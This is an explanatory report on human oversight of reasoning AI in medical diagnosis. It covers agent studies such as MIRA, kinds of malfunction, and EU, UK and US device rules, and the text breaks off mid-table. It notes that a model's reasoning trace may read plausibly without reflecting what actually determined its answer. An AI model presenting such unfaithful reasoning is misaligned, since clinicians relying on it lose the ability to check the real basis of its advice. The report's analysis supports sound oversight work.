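# Human oversight of reasoning AI in medical diagnosis and treatment, and how to limit harm when it fails

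## What a reasoning system does in a clinic, and what oversight and malfunction mean

Human oversight of medical AI means the arrangements that let a competent person understand, question, override or stop a system in time to make a difference. The systems discussed here run on large language models, programs that generate text one fragment at a time from patterns in their training data. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce intermediate steps before its answer. The text of those steps is the reasoning trace, and the clinician may see all of it, a summary or none. A trace can read like a colleague's working notes, but fluent prose does not guarantee faithfulness, the degree to which the trace reflects what actually determined the answer.

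Most of these systems count as clinical decision support, which is software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a particular patient. A few issue instructions or orders themselves.

### From a record to a recommendation

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in unusual detail. The system, MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), ran inside a sealed electronic health record with no connection to real care. Each encounter starts with the main symptom noted at triage. At each turn, the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, either writes a question to the patient or calls a tool by filling in a structured request that ordinary software carries out. Eleven tools cover the physical examination, laboratory tests, imaging, drugs, procedures and other tasks, with more than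 85,000 options between them. Each result is added to the conversation as text, so every later step depends on what came before.

One of the tools, Plan, sends the whole conversation to a reasoning model, o1-preview, which works through intermediate steps and returns a plan for the next tests or treatments. The encounter ends when the model calls the Admission tool and gives a working diagnosis. If the model hasn't done this after 20 turns, the software forces it to. In a typical appendicitis case, the sequence was history, plan, examination, blood tests, imaging, drugs, a request for surgery, and admission.

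Many clinical products add retrieval, in which software searches guidelines or journal articles and puts the passages it finds in the model's input before the model answers. MIRA searches only for procedure codes. Ferber and colleagues suggest that a literature lookup might close some of MIRA's remaining gaps in treatment.

A single-purpose image classifier is much easier to supervise than MIRA. A program that grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease takes one kind of picture and returns, say, "refer", "do not refer" or "image unusable". A tester can list every possible output in advance, collect photographs with known answers and count the errors of each type. Nobody can test MIRA this way, because there are far too many possible sequences of questions, tests and drugs to try. Its software blocks any laboratory code outside a list of 246, so the model cannot order a blood test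 that does not exist, but it can still order the wrong test or finish before ordering the right one.

### Ability and current use

Ferber and colleagues compared MIRA with physicians on 311 cases from real hospital records. Both had the same chat and tools. MIRA reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a mixed group of four residents and two board-certified physicians. That is roughly 38 wrong diagnoses for MIRA and 68 for the board-certified group. MIRA's accuracy varied widely by disease. On the full set of 574 cases, it was 98.6% for appendicitis and 72.4% for pneumonia.

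The test conditions favored MIRA. Every patient had one of eight diagnoses and was played by a second language model answering from hospital notes. One referee, in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), objected that the cases left out patients with several illnesses or vague complaints, who are common in emergency departments. Another noted that all the patients had needed admission. The published paper includes a separate test on 80 cases, about half of them patients who could go home. MIRA admitted everyone who needed admission, but also 30% of the patients with pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) who did not. The 87.8% is decent evidence that a language-model agent can work up a common, single-problem emergency about as well as physicians using an unfamiliar interface. Because the range of diagnoses is still narrow, it does not show how accurate the agent would be in a real waiting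 room, where many patients have none of the eight conditions.

The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* noted that both of MIRA's underlying models were already out of date on publication. Newer models have not changed the result much. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) ran a similar agent on a seven-disease version of the task. It scored 90.7% with GPT-5.2 and 90.0% with an open-weight model on local hardware. Errors in the answer key may explain part of the remaining shortfall. Physicians reviewed 181 of the cases and, in 4.4% of them, judged the agent's diagnosis valid even though it differed from the recorded one.

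Physicians are already using AI without waiting for trials on real patients. According to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 81% of US physicians now use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. That figure covers AI of every kind, including note-writing software, so it is weak evidence of how many use it for diagnosis. A more relevant figure comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), in which nearly 40% of respondents used AI to summarise research and standards of care.

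Usage records from OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions, give a more direct measure. Its monthly active users, who are clinicians of all kinds, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, which reports a study in the journal JAMA. Among physicians' queries, 33.1% concerned treatment and management and 13.9% diagnosis. These figures call for some caution because the company supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors. About 70% of surgeons' queries were about non-surgical topics, which matters for oversight because surgeons are presumably less likely to notice mistakes in answers outside their specialty.

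### An invented urgent-care service

A hypothetical urgent-care service sees 1,000 patients a week; all its figures are assumptions. Each patient types a description of the problem into a tablet, and a nurse adds temperature, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level. A reasoning model reads this information and the patient's existing record, retrieves local guidance, and drafts a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a plan covering tests, treatment and when to come back. A clinician then sees the patient, edits or rejects the draft, and signs before any order goes out.

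Under the EU's AI Act, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name is the provider, and the clinic that uses the system is the deployer.

### Three forms of oversight

In the urgent-care service, a person must approve each output before anything happens to a patient. In theory this gives the most control, but it depends on someone paying real attention 1,000 times a week. Its typical weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overridden it.

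Under live supervision, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. For example, the clinic could let the model order chest X-rays on its own while a nurse watches the queue on a screen and can cancel any request. This works only if the nurse can spot a bad request and cancel it before the patient is in the X-ray room. Live supervision suits slow or reversible actions, but is a poor fit for giving a fast-acting drug.

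A person can also set limits in advance and audit afterwards. The physician Rajiva Gupta, in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, cites UpDoc, a product the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025. It gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the software may withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help. Most of the human judgement therefore comes before the system runs. An audit usually comes too late to help the patient whose case it examines, but it can protect later patients.

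One clinic may well use all of these for different tasks. In each case, the person overseeing the system needs the knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome. If the urgent-care rota leaves the clinician no time to open the patient's record before signing, the service has no human oversight in the sense defined above. Despite MIRA's autonomy, Ferber and colleagues expect early adoption to centre on narrow, high-volume tasks under explicit physician review, such as reconciling a patient's existing medicines.

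### Kinds of malfunction

Malfunction here means any failure to perform as intended, such as a wrong or missing output. The clinician who signs off can see some kinds of malfunction much more easily than others.

| Malfunction | Example in the urgent-care service | Visible to the signing clinician? |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answer | The draft puts muscle strain first, with no hint of doubt, for a patient with a clot in the lung | Sometimes, if the examination or record contradicts it |
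| Omission | The plan leaves out a pregnancy test before a CT scan | Only if the clinician works out independently what the plan needs |
| Drift out of scope | The model drafts a plan for a child in a service approved for adults | Usually, if the clinician knows the limits |
| Inconsistent answers | A second run on the same record would give a different first diagnosis | No, because the clinician sees one run |
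| Outage | No draft appears, or the laboratory feed fails and the model drafts without results | A total outage, yes; a partial one, often not |
| Unnoticed change after an update | The provider replaces the model and drafts begin to recommend fewer blood tests | Rarely, because each draft looks reasonable by itself |

Omissions are probably the most serious of these for a service that relies on a clinician's signature, because a clinician can strike out a harmful recommendation but has nothing on the page to react to when one is missing. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) built a test from 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, the AI recommendations carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, against 37%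 for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were errors of omission, meaning failures to recommend something the patient needed. The rest were errors of commission, meaning harmful recommendations.

A model can miss important information while gathering facts, before it drafts any plan. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds and made them request each piece of information. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which included the genetic results that guide treatment. The best model scored 68.1% overall. An exam question that supplies the complete case would not expose this fault, and a clinician reading a tidy draft would not see it without checking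 which results the model had looked at.

The same input can produce different outputs because language models normally choose each fragment of text partly at random, and in a system with many steps a small early difference can grow. Zhang and colleagues used this variation as a warning signal by running each case five times. The diagnoses agreed closely across the runs in 49.4% of cases, and 98.9% of those diagnoses were correct; the other cases would go to a clinician. Agreement separated right from wrong diagnoses better than the probability that the model had assigned to its own words (0.860 against 0.747 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some wrong diagnoses had high probabilities. Agreement can also mislead, since a model can repeat the same mistake in all five runs.

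Rewording a case can also change the model's answer. When Wu and colleagues altered details that should not have affected the right advice, every model performed worse. A clinician who reads one draft answer to one wording of the case cannot notice this, or a change in the answer after an update. Zhang and colleagues list version stability among the reasons for a hospital to run a model on its own machines, where a new version arrives only when the hospital installs it.

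### Hazard, harm, severity and probability

Medical device engineers describe such failures using terms from ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk management. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is one in which a person is exposed to a hazard, which can then lead to harm. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Severity measures how bad the possible consequences are, and risk combines severity with the probability that the harm occurs.

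In the urgent-care service, a draft that overlooks a clot in the lung is a hazard. The hazardous situation arises when the clinician signs the draft and the patient goes home untreated. The harm is the injury the clot then causes, which may be fatal.

The probability has two parts: the chance that the hazardous situation occurs, and the chance that it then leads to harm. If 20 of the 1,000 weekly drafts omit something serious and clinicians supply the missing item in 15 of them, five patients leave without it, a probability of 0.5%. If one in ten of those patients comes to harm, an average of 26 patients are harmed each year. If hurried clinicians catch only 10 of the 20 omissions, the figure doubles to 52, although the model has not changed. A telephone call to each patient the next morning would reduce the second part of the probability by finding some of the untreated patients before the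 harm occurs.

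## Finding out what European and British law requires

A hospital in the European Union that wants a reasoning model to help with diagnosis has to deal with two laws. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR) governs the product's safety and clinical evidence. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI systems, including human oversight. How the AI Act treats a medical product depends largely on its class under the MDR, so settling the device questions first saves time.

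### Intended purpose and device class

Under the MDR, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as the diagnosis, prognosis or treatment of disease in people. The manufacturer's own documents are the evidence of that intention. The AI Act takes the same approach. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, the technical documentation and any "promotional or sales materials and statements". A promise of better diagnoses on a sales page therefore counts as evidence, regardless of the terms of use.

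The invented urgent-care system is a medical device because its provider sells it for drafting diagnoses and plans for individual patients. A search tool that returned the same local guidance without using any patient's details probably would not be one.

Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR sets the class of most medical software. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that neither supplies such information nor monitors the body's processes is Class I.

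On a literal reading of Rule 11, the urgent-care system is in Class III, because a draft that ranks muscle strain above a clot in the lung could contribute to a death. Its provider would probably argue for a lower class because a clinician examines every patient before signing. The wording of Rule 11 weakens that argument, since the class depends on what the decision could do to the patient, and the rule is already written for software whose information somebody uses to decide. The class affects the cost and depth of the assessment, but not the system's status under the AI Act.

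### From the device class to the high-risk class

The manufacturer of ordinary Class I software checks its own product and declares that it complies. From Class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products before they go on sale.

Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes medical AI high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) contains guidance on this rule from the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities agree on common interpretations. A table from the guidance, reproduced by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists Class IIa, IIb and III devices as high-risk. It excludes ordinary Class I devices, and it excludes devices that a hospital makes for its own use unless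 a notified body has assessed them. Hogan Lovells also notes that high-risk status does not move a device into a higher MDR class.

The urgent-care system meets both conditions, so it is high-risk. Neither law exempts it for offering only decision support. Rule 11 covers information that feeds into a clinician's decision, so requiring a clinician's signature does not take the product below Class IIa. The AI Act's exemption for systems that perform a narrow or preparatory task, in Article 6(3), applies only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, not to medical devices under Article 6(1). A 2026 exclusion for "user assistance" does not apply either, because it concerns components, and here the AI system is the device.

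### Ancillary features and the malfunction test

The exclusion for components comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under the new Article 6(1a), an AI feature is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), however, an AI system still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

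Suppose the provider of the urgent-care system adds two AI features. The first predicts how long each appointment will last so that the receptionist can plan the day. If it fails, patients wait longer and the clinic goes back to its old timetable, so the feature is probably outside the high-risk rules. The second shortens the patient's typed description to two lines for the clinician. A summary that drops "I take blood thinners" could lead to a dangerous prescription, so this feature fails the malfunction test, even though the provider may describe it as a convenience.

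The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, welcomes the room this gives manufacturers to exclude purely ancillary features. That room may be small for language models. The amendment's recitals let the provider's stated purpose decide whether a component has a safety function, but the malfunction test depends on consequences, which a provider cannot remove by describing the feature differently. The Act does not define "malfunctioning", and no court has yet had to decide whether it covers a fluent summary that omits a drug. On any ordinary reading it does, since the feature has not done its job.

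### What the provider must build

Most of the high-risk requirements apply to the provider. AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), a plain-text copy of the Act, contains the original wording of Articles 9 and 15, which the amendment did not change.

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, take into account what monitoring reveals after launch, and adopt measures against these risks. The provider must first remove or reduce each risk through design as far as is technically feasible, then control what remains, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual is therefore a poor substitute for a software change that could prevent the fault.

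Foreseeable misuse includes any misuse that may result from predictable human behaviour. It is predictable that a tired clinician will sign a draft without opening the record, so the urgent-care provider has to estimate how often that might happen and what harm could follow. It can do this within the ISO 14971 process it already runs for the MDR, because Article 9(10) allows it to combine the two processes.

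Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state accuracy levels in the instructions, and the system must perform consistently throughout its life. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from its contact with people and other systems. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness but does not require any particular plan. If the laboratory feed fails in the urgent-care clinic, a fail-safe design would withhold the draft or mark the missing results instead of drafting as if the tests had never been ordered. The article sets no numerical limit on how far answers may vary between runs, so the provider and the notified body have to decide what "consistently" means for a reasoning model.

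Article 14 deals with human oversight. In the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Some the provider builds in, and others it specifies for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

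- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

For the urgent-care system, the provider could meet these requirements with instructions that name the conditions the model often misses, a draft that lists the results the model used, and a reject button as easy to reach as the approve button. To stop the system safely, the clinic would need to be able to switch to its ordinary forms without losing the information patients have already typed.

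Article 14's wording on automation bias is weak. The provider must enable clinicians to stay aware of the bias, but the article includes no test of whether they catch errors, which has to be measured in experiments. The article also does not require a reasoning trace. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example, so a provider could use something else, such as links to the passages in the record behind each suggestion. *Human oversight guideline*, a detailed guide to the article from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA), may help a provider turn the short legal text into a specification.

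### What the hospital must do

The hospital's own duties are in Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out in full. Many of them depend on something the provider has to supply.

| Matter | Provider's duty | Hospital's duty as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Write them, including known limits and accuracy | Take measures to ensure that staff follow them |
| Oversight | Build in the controls and specify what the hospital must add | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support they need |
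| Input data | Specify what the system needs | Ensure that data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Logs | Make the system record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Collect and review experience from use | Watch the system in operation and pass relevant findings to the provider |

A clinic does not meet the requirement for authority if the junior doctor it names as overseer cannot reject a draft without a manager's approval. The article lets the hospital organise its own staff, so it sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. A regulator could still argue that a clinician who has one minute to review each draft lacks "the necessary support".

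If the hospital has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. It can realistically suspend use only if it can still treat its patients without the system. The hospital also has a separate duty to report serious incidents. Before introducing the system, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

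The duty in Article 26 to tell patients about an AI system applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, so it does not automatically cover a diagnostic device. Annex III includes emergency healthcare patient triage. If the urgent-care clinic let its model decide which patients a clinician sees first, the system would probably fall into both high-risk categories, and the clinic would have to inform patients. Other laws, particularly on data protection and consent to treatment, may require the clinic to inform patients even when Article 26 does not.

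### The 2026 amendment and what binds a hospital today

Manufacturers had hoped to avoid applying both laws side by side. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of its Annex I, but reach products covered by the laws in Section B only through later changes to those laws. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* reports that the revision would put AI-specific requirements in the MDR and make it the main regime for medical AI. The industry pressed for a similar result in the separate negotiations on the AI Act.

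Negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 7 May 2026. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reported the same day that the deal exempted industrial AI, following pressure from Germany, but not medical devices. The trade body said this was not the outcome it had sought.

The final text in the Official Journal confirms the report. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. They also delayed the high-risk requirements for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. For the uses in Annex III, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027. A triage system that is also a medical device follows the MDR's assessment procedure, but it is unclear from the amendment which date applies, so a clinic would be safer preparing for the earlier one.

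Manufacturers may still get some relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules specifying where parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 may be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection. These rules cannot reduce the hospital's duties under Article 26, which is outside that range. They could limit Article 14, but that would be hard to justify because the MDR has no provision devoted to human oversight.

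Both sides of the wider debate warn of delay. Industry blames duplicated requirements, while Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that fragmented rules and legal uncertainty can also slow adoption, because hospitals and patients need to trust a system before they use it. The December 2025 proposal prolongs that uncertainty for anyone planning a purchase beyond 2028.

In October 2026, therefore, Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26 do not yet bind the urgent-care provider or its clinic. The MDR does apply, so the provider cannot lawfully sell the system without a certificate from a notified body. A hospital should ask to see the certificate and check that the intended purpose on it matches the planned use. Data protection law and national rules on professional conduct also apply.

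One AI Act duty already applies directly to hospitals. Article 4, which the amendment softened, requires providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, taking account of the staff's training and the patients concerned. Providers and deployers do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level of literacy.

Even in August 2028 the high-risk rules will not apply to every product. If a provider lawfully puts the first unit of an AI system on the market before that date, the Act also exempts later units, provided the design does not change significantly. The exemption covers the system's operators, including deployers. Systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that may apply to many public hospitals, depending on their legal status. A reasoning system may not stay exempt for long, because replacing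 its underlying model could well be a significant design change. A hospital that buys a system in 2027 would do well to include the Article 14 and 26 measures in the contract.

### A general chatbot used for diagnosis

Many clinicians can use a general chatbot whose maker states that it is not for medical use. If the maker's marketing matches that statement, the chatbot has no medical purpose, so it is not a medical device and Article 6(1) does not apply. A doctor who asks it about a patient gets none of the protections described above. No notified body has examined its diagnostic accuracy, and its maker has no duty to build in clinical oversight. The doctor is still answerable under professional rules, and the hospital is answerable under data protection law if patient details leave its systems.

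A hospital may take on the provider's legal duties if it adopts the chatbot for diagnosis. Under Article 25(1), this happens when a deployer changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. It also happens when a deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. An individual doctor's occasional question probably does not change the intended purpose. A hospital that connects the chatbot to patient records, writes standing instructions for diagnosis and tells staff to use it on every patient has almost certainly changed it. The Act draws no clear line between these cases, and a hospital that knows its doctors rely on a chatbot but has no policy is taking a legal risk.

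Whether the repurposed chatbot becomes high-risk again depends on whether a notified body must assess it. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a hospital make devices for its own patients without that assessment. The hospital must meet the MDR's general safety requirements, run a quality management system, keep the device within its own legal entity and show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. If it does, the system is not high-risk under the coordination group's guidance. Oddly, a homemade diagnostic tool could therefore face fewer AI Act duties than a commercial one. But the exemption is risky for a hospital to rely on, because connecting a commercial chatbot to patient records may not count as making a device, and each newly certified product makes it harder to show that no equivalent exists.

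A hospital that fails the in-house conditions needs a notified body like any other manufacturer, and from August 2028 it would be the provider of a high-risk system. The amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to give the new one documentation, information on known failure modes, and technical access, unless the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot maker with such a disclaimer would not have to help the hospital, which could then be responsible for a model it cannot inspect.

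### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, so no statute gives British hospitals a general duty like those in Article 14 or 26. In Great Britain, medical software comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. Northern Ireland applies the EU's MDR. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the rules.

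Intended purpose again decides whether software is a medical device. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes recent MHRA guidance on ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and writes them up. Under that guidance, products intended solely for transcribing, summarising, drafting letters or suggesting codes for a clinician to review are not regulated as medical devices. The urgent-care system proposes diagnoses and treatment, so it would be a device in Great Britain too.

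However, its class could be much lower. The older rules have no counterpart to Rule 11, and manufacturers often place decision-support software in Class I and declare its compliance themselves. The urgent-care provider might therefore sell a product in Manchester without outside assessment, even though the same product would need a notified body's assessment in Munich. A hospital in Manchester should not treat MHRA registration as evidence that anyone has independently tested the system.

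The government's advisers have criticised this gap. In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body with no statutory powers, which published its final report on 10 September 2026. According to HTN, the commission found that the risks and benefits of many AI products are poorly understood because manufacturers declare them Class I themselves, and that some may need more oversight before use. It recommended a clearer definition of a medical device and a new classification system. In the commission's earlier call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure doesn't measure opinion across the health service.

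According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission also proposed that new models first receive a limited authorisation, with close supervision until they had proved safe in real use. Monitoring would continue throughout a product's life, and the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers. This approach would suit reasoning models better than a single approval, because a provider can replace the underlying model after the assessment. Hospitals would also help gather the evidence, and the Health Foundation's chief executive questioned whether the NHS has the capacity and skills for that.

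None of these proposals is law. According to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) page, a cross-government response will follow separately. A British hospital can already act on one recommendation by stating in the purchase contract which risk controls the manufacturer provides and which the hospital provides. The commission recommended this so that frontline staff would not carry the whole responsibility for a system once it is in use. For the urgent-care clinic, the contract could require a working stop control, a written list of known weaknesses and notice before any model update. An EU clinic could expect its provider to address all three under the AI Act from August 2028.

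## Finding out what United States law requires

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a diagnostic system depends partly on clinician oversight. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, but in 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from that definition. Developers can sell excluded software without showing it to the FDA first. A hospital that wants to know whether anyone outside the company has examined a product should first check whether it is excluded.

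### The four criteria

The exclusion is in section 360j(o) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. It applies only if the developer intends the software to meet all four of these criteria:

1. **Data:** it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
2. **Medical information:** it displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
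3. **Recommendations:** it supports or advises a health care professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. **Independent review:** it enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

A product's intended use matters as much under United States law as its intended purpose does in Europe. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a new feature or a single marketing claim can change a product's status even if the technology stays the same.

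The U.S. Code lets the health secretary bring an excluded software function back under regulation if its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment. Among other factors, the secretary must weigh whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice.

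### What a reasoning model may read and recommend

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but developers can use it to judge when to expect enforcement.

A reasoning model that reads only text can usually meet the data criterion, because the FDA treats a single blood pressure reading or a written radiology report as medical information. Software is a device if it analyses a pattern, such as hourly oxygen readings, or any image for a medical purpose, such as the radiology scan itself. If the urgent-care provider let patients photograph a rash for the model to assess, that function would therefore be a device.

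The medical information criterion is harder to apply. Patient records and published guidelines meet it easily, but a language model's training data usually mixes textbooks with web pages that no clinician has vetted. In one of the FDA's examples, software that drafts a radiology summary becomes subject to enforcement if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that cannot be traced to well-understood and accepted sources. Retrieving guidelines reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the model still interprets each passage using what it learned in training. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the FDA does not address tools built on novel data or proprietary algorithms.

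Under the recommendations criterion, the software may offer a ranked list of diagnoses or treatments but may not replace or direct the professional's judgement. The FDA defines a health care professional as an individual licensed, registered or certified by a state or other government body. This definition includes nurses, pharmacists and technologists but excludes a second AI model that checks the first one's drafts, however accurate it is.

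### Independent review of the basis

Reasoning models have the most trouble with the independent review criterion. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the labelling or the software itself give the professional:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the information the software needs, how to obtain it and what quality it must have;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the software, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
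- the facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

The last item must appear in the output for each patient. Developers may use other methods, as long as the professional can still review the basis independently.

Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail it expects software to give clinicians. Both involve software that searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved drugs for a patient. The cancer version is not a device, because it gives the clinician the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, and a note of which studies best match the patient. The depression version is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies. Another example, software trained on 100,000 mammography cases from ten clinical sites, is also a device, partly because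 the clinician cannot see which variables influenced its advice.

A reasoning model's developer can list the inputs and describe the training, but usually cannot say which variables determined a particular answer. A reasoning trace can fill that gap only if it is faithful. Otherwise, a clinician who reads it has reviewed a plausible argument for the recommendation without seeing its actual basis. The FDA has not said whether a trace is enough. Its guidance mentions AI only in a list of methods developers might describe, and Covington points out that it does not explain how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), warns that the more the software is a "black box" to professionals, the more likely the FDA is to call it a device.

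The urgent-care provider would be safer showing material that the clinician can check without trusting the model. Next to each suggestion, the screen could show the relevant guideline passage, the patient details that match it, and any results the model could not find. The FDA describes a similar display in an example of kidney-failure software that meets the criterion. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a display improves clinicians' decisions, but the FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

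Independent review also takes time. If a clinician needs two minutes to check the basis of each draft, the service needs about 33 hours of clinician time a week for its 1,000 patients. The main weakness of the statutory criterion as a safeguard is that it depends on what the developer intends, so a product could remain unregulated in a clinic that provides none of those hours.

### What changed in January 2026

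In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gave one specific answer as a device. Developers who wanted to avoid this had to offer a list of options, even when only one was sensible for the patient. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, a policy called enforcement discretion. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) argue that such software still fails the recommendations criterion. The FDA has chosen not to regulate it and could change its mind.

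One of the new examples closely resembles the urgent-care system. The software uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest possible diagnoses, and it may give only one if the alternatives are highly improbable. A professional then reviews and finalises the result. This is risky because the model determines which alternatives are improbable. If it wrongly rules out a clot in the lung and shows only muscle strain, the clinician has no list of alternatives as a reminder to consider the clot. Covington notes that the FDA does not define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

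The FDA also no longer says that every risk score for a specific disease makes software a device. It may now exercise enforcement discretion for software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke, but software that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours is a device.

The FDA also moved its objection to time-critical software from the recommendations criterion to the independent review criterion. It reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, which increases automation bias. The reissue on 29 January deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

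Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) says this move expands what developers can offer without regulation. That is probably wrong, because software must meet all four criteria to avoid regulation, and an urgent use now fails a different one. Gonzalez and Newberger, like Covington, conclude that the result is the same in practice. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the FDA supports its concern with a single article from 2004, and that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. One article is thin support, but physicians can make urgent decisions often without checking software well when they do.

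The disclosure recommendations are now less demanding. The FDA accepts a summary of the software's general approach, with as much detail as the user needs, and asks developers to put the most relevant information first. A busy clinician may find a short explanation more useful than a long technical file. A summary also lets a company reveal less about how its product works.

Two important questions remain open. The first is what counts as time-critical. A prediction for the next 24 hours is time-critical and an estimate of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant is not, but the FDA sets no boundary between them.

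It is also unclear how the FDA will treat software for patients. The exclusion covers only advice to professionals, so software that advises patients or their caregivers can be a device even if it shows the full basis for its advice. The FDA refers developers to older policies, including its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), under which it does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk software. The reissued guidance also still refers to a document on the clinical evaluation of software, which the FDA withdrew on 7 January, according to Mondaq. Covington reported that the FDA planned to revise the 2019 policy during the 2026 financial year, which might clarify how it will treat symptom checkers. If the urgent-care tablet showed the model's draft to patients while they waited, the provider would need to assess that function separately.

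### The urgent-care service under the criteria

The result for the urgent-care system depends on the patient. For example, it could differ between a patient who has had a sore throat for three days and one who has sudden weakness in one arm.

| Criterion | Sore throat | Suspected stroke |
|---|---|---|
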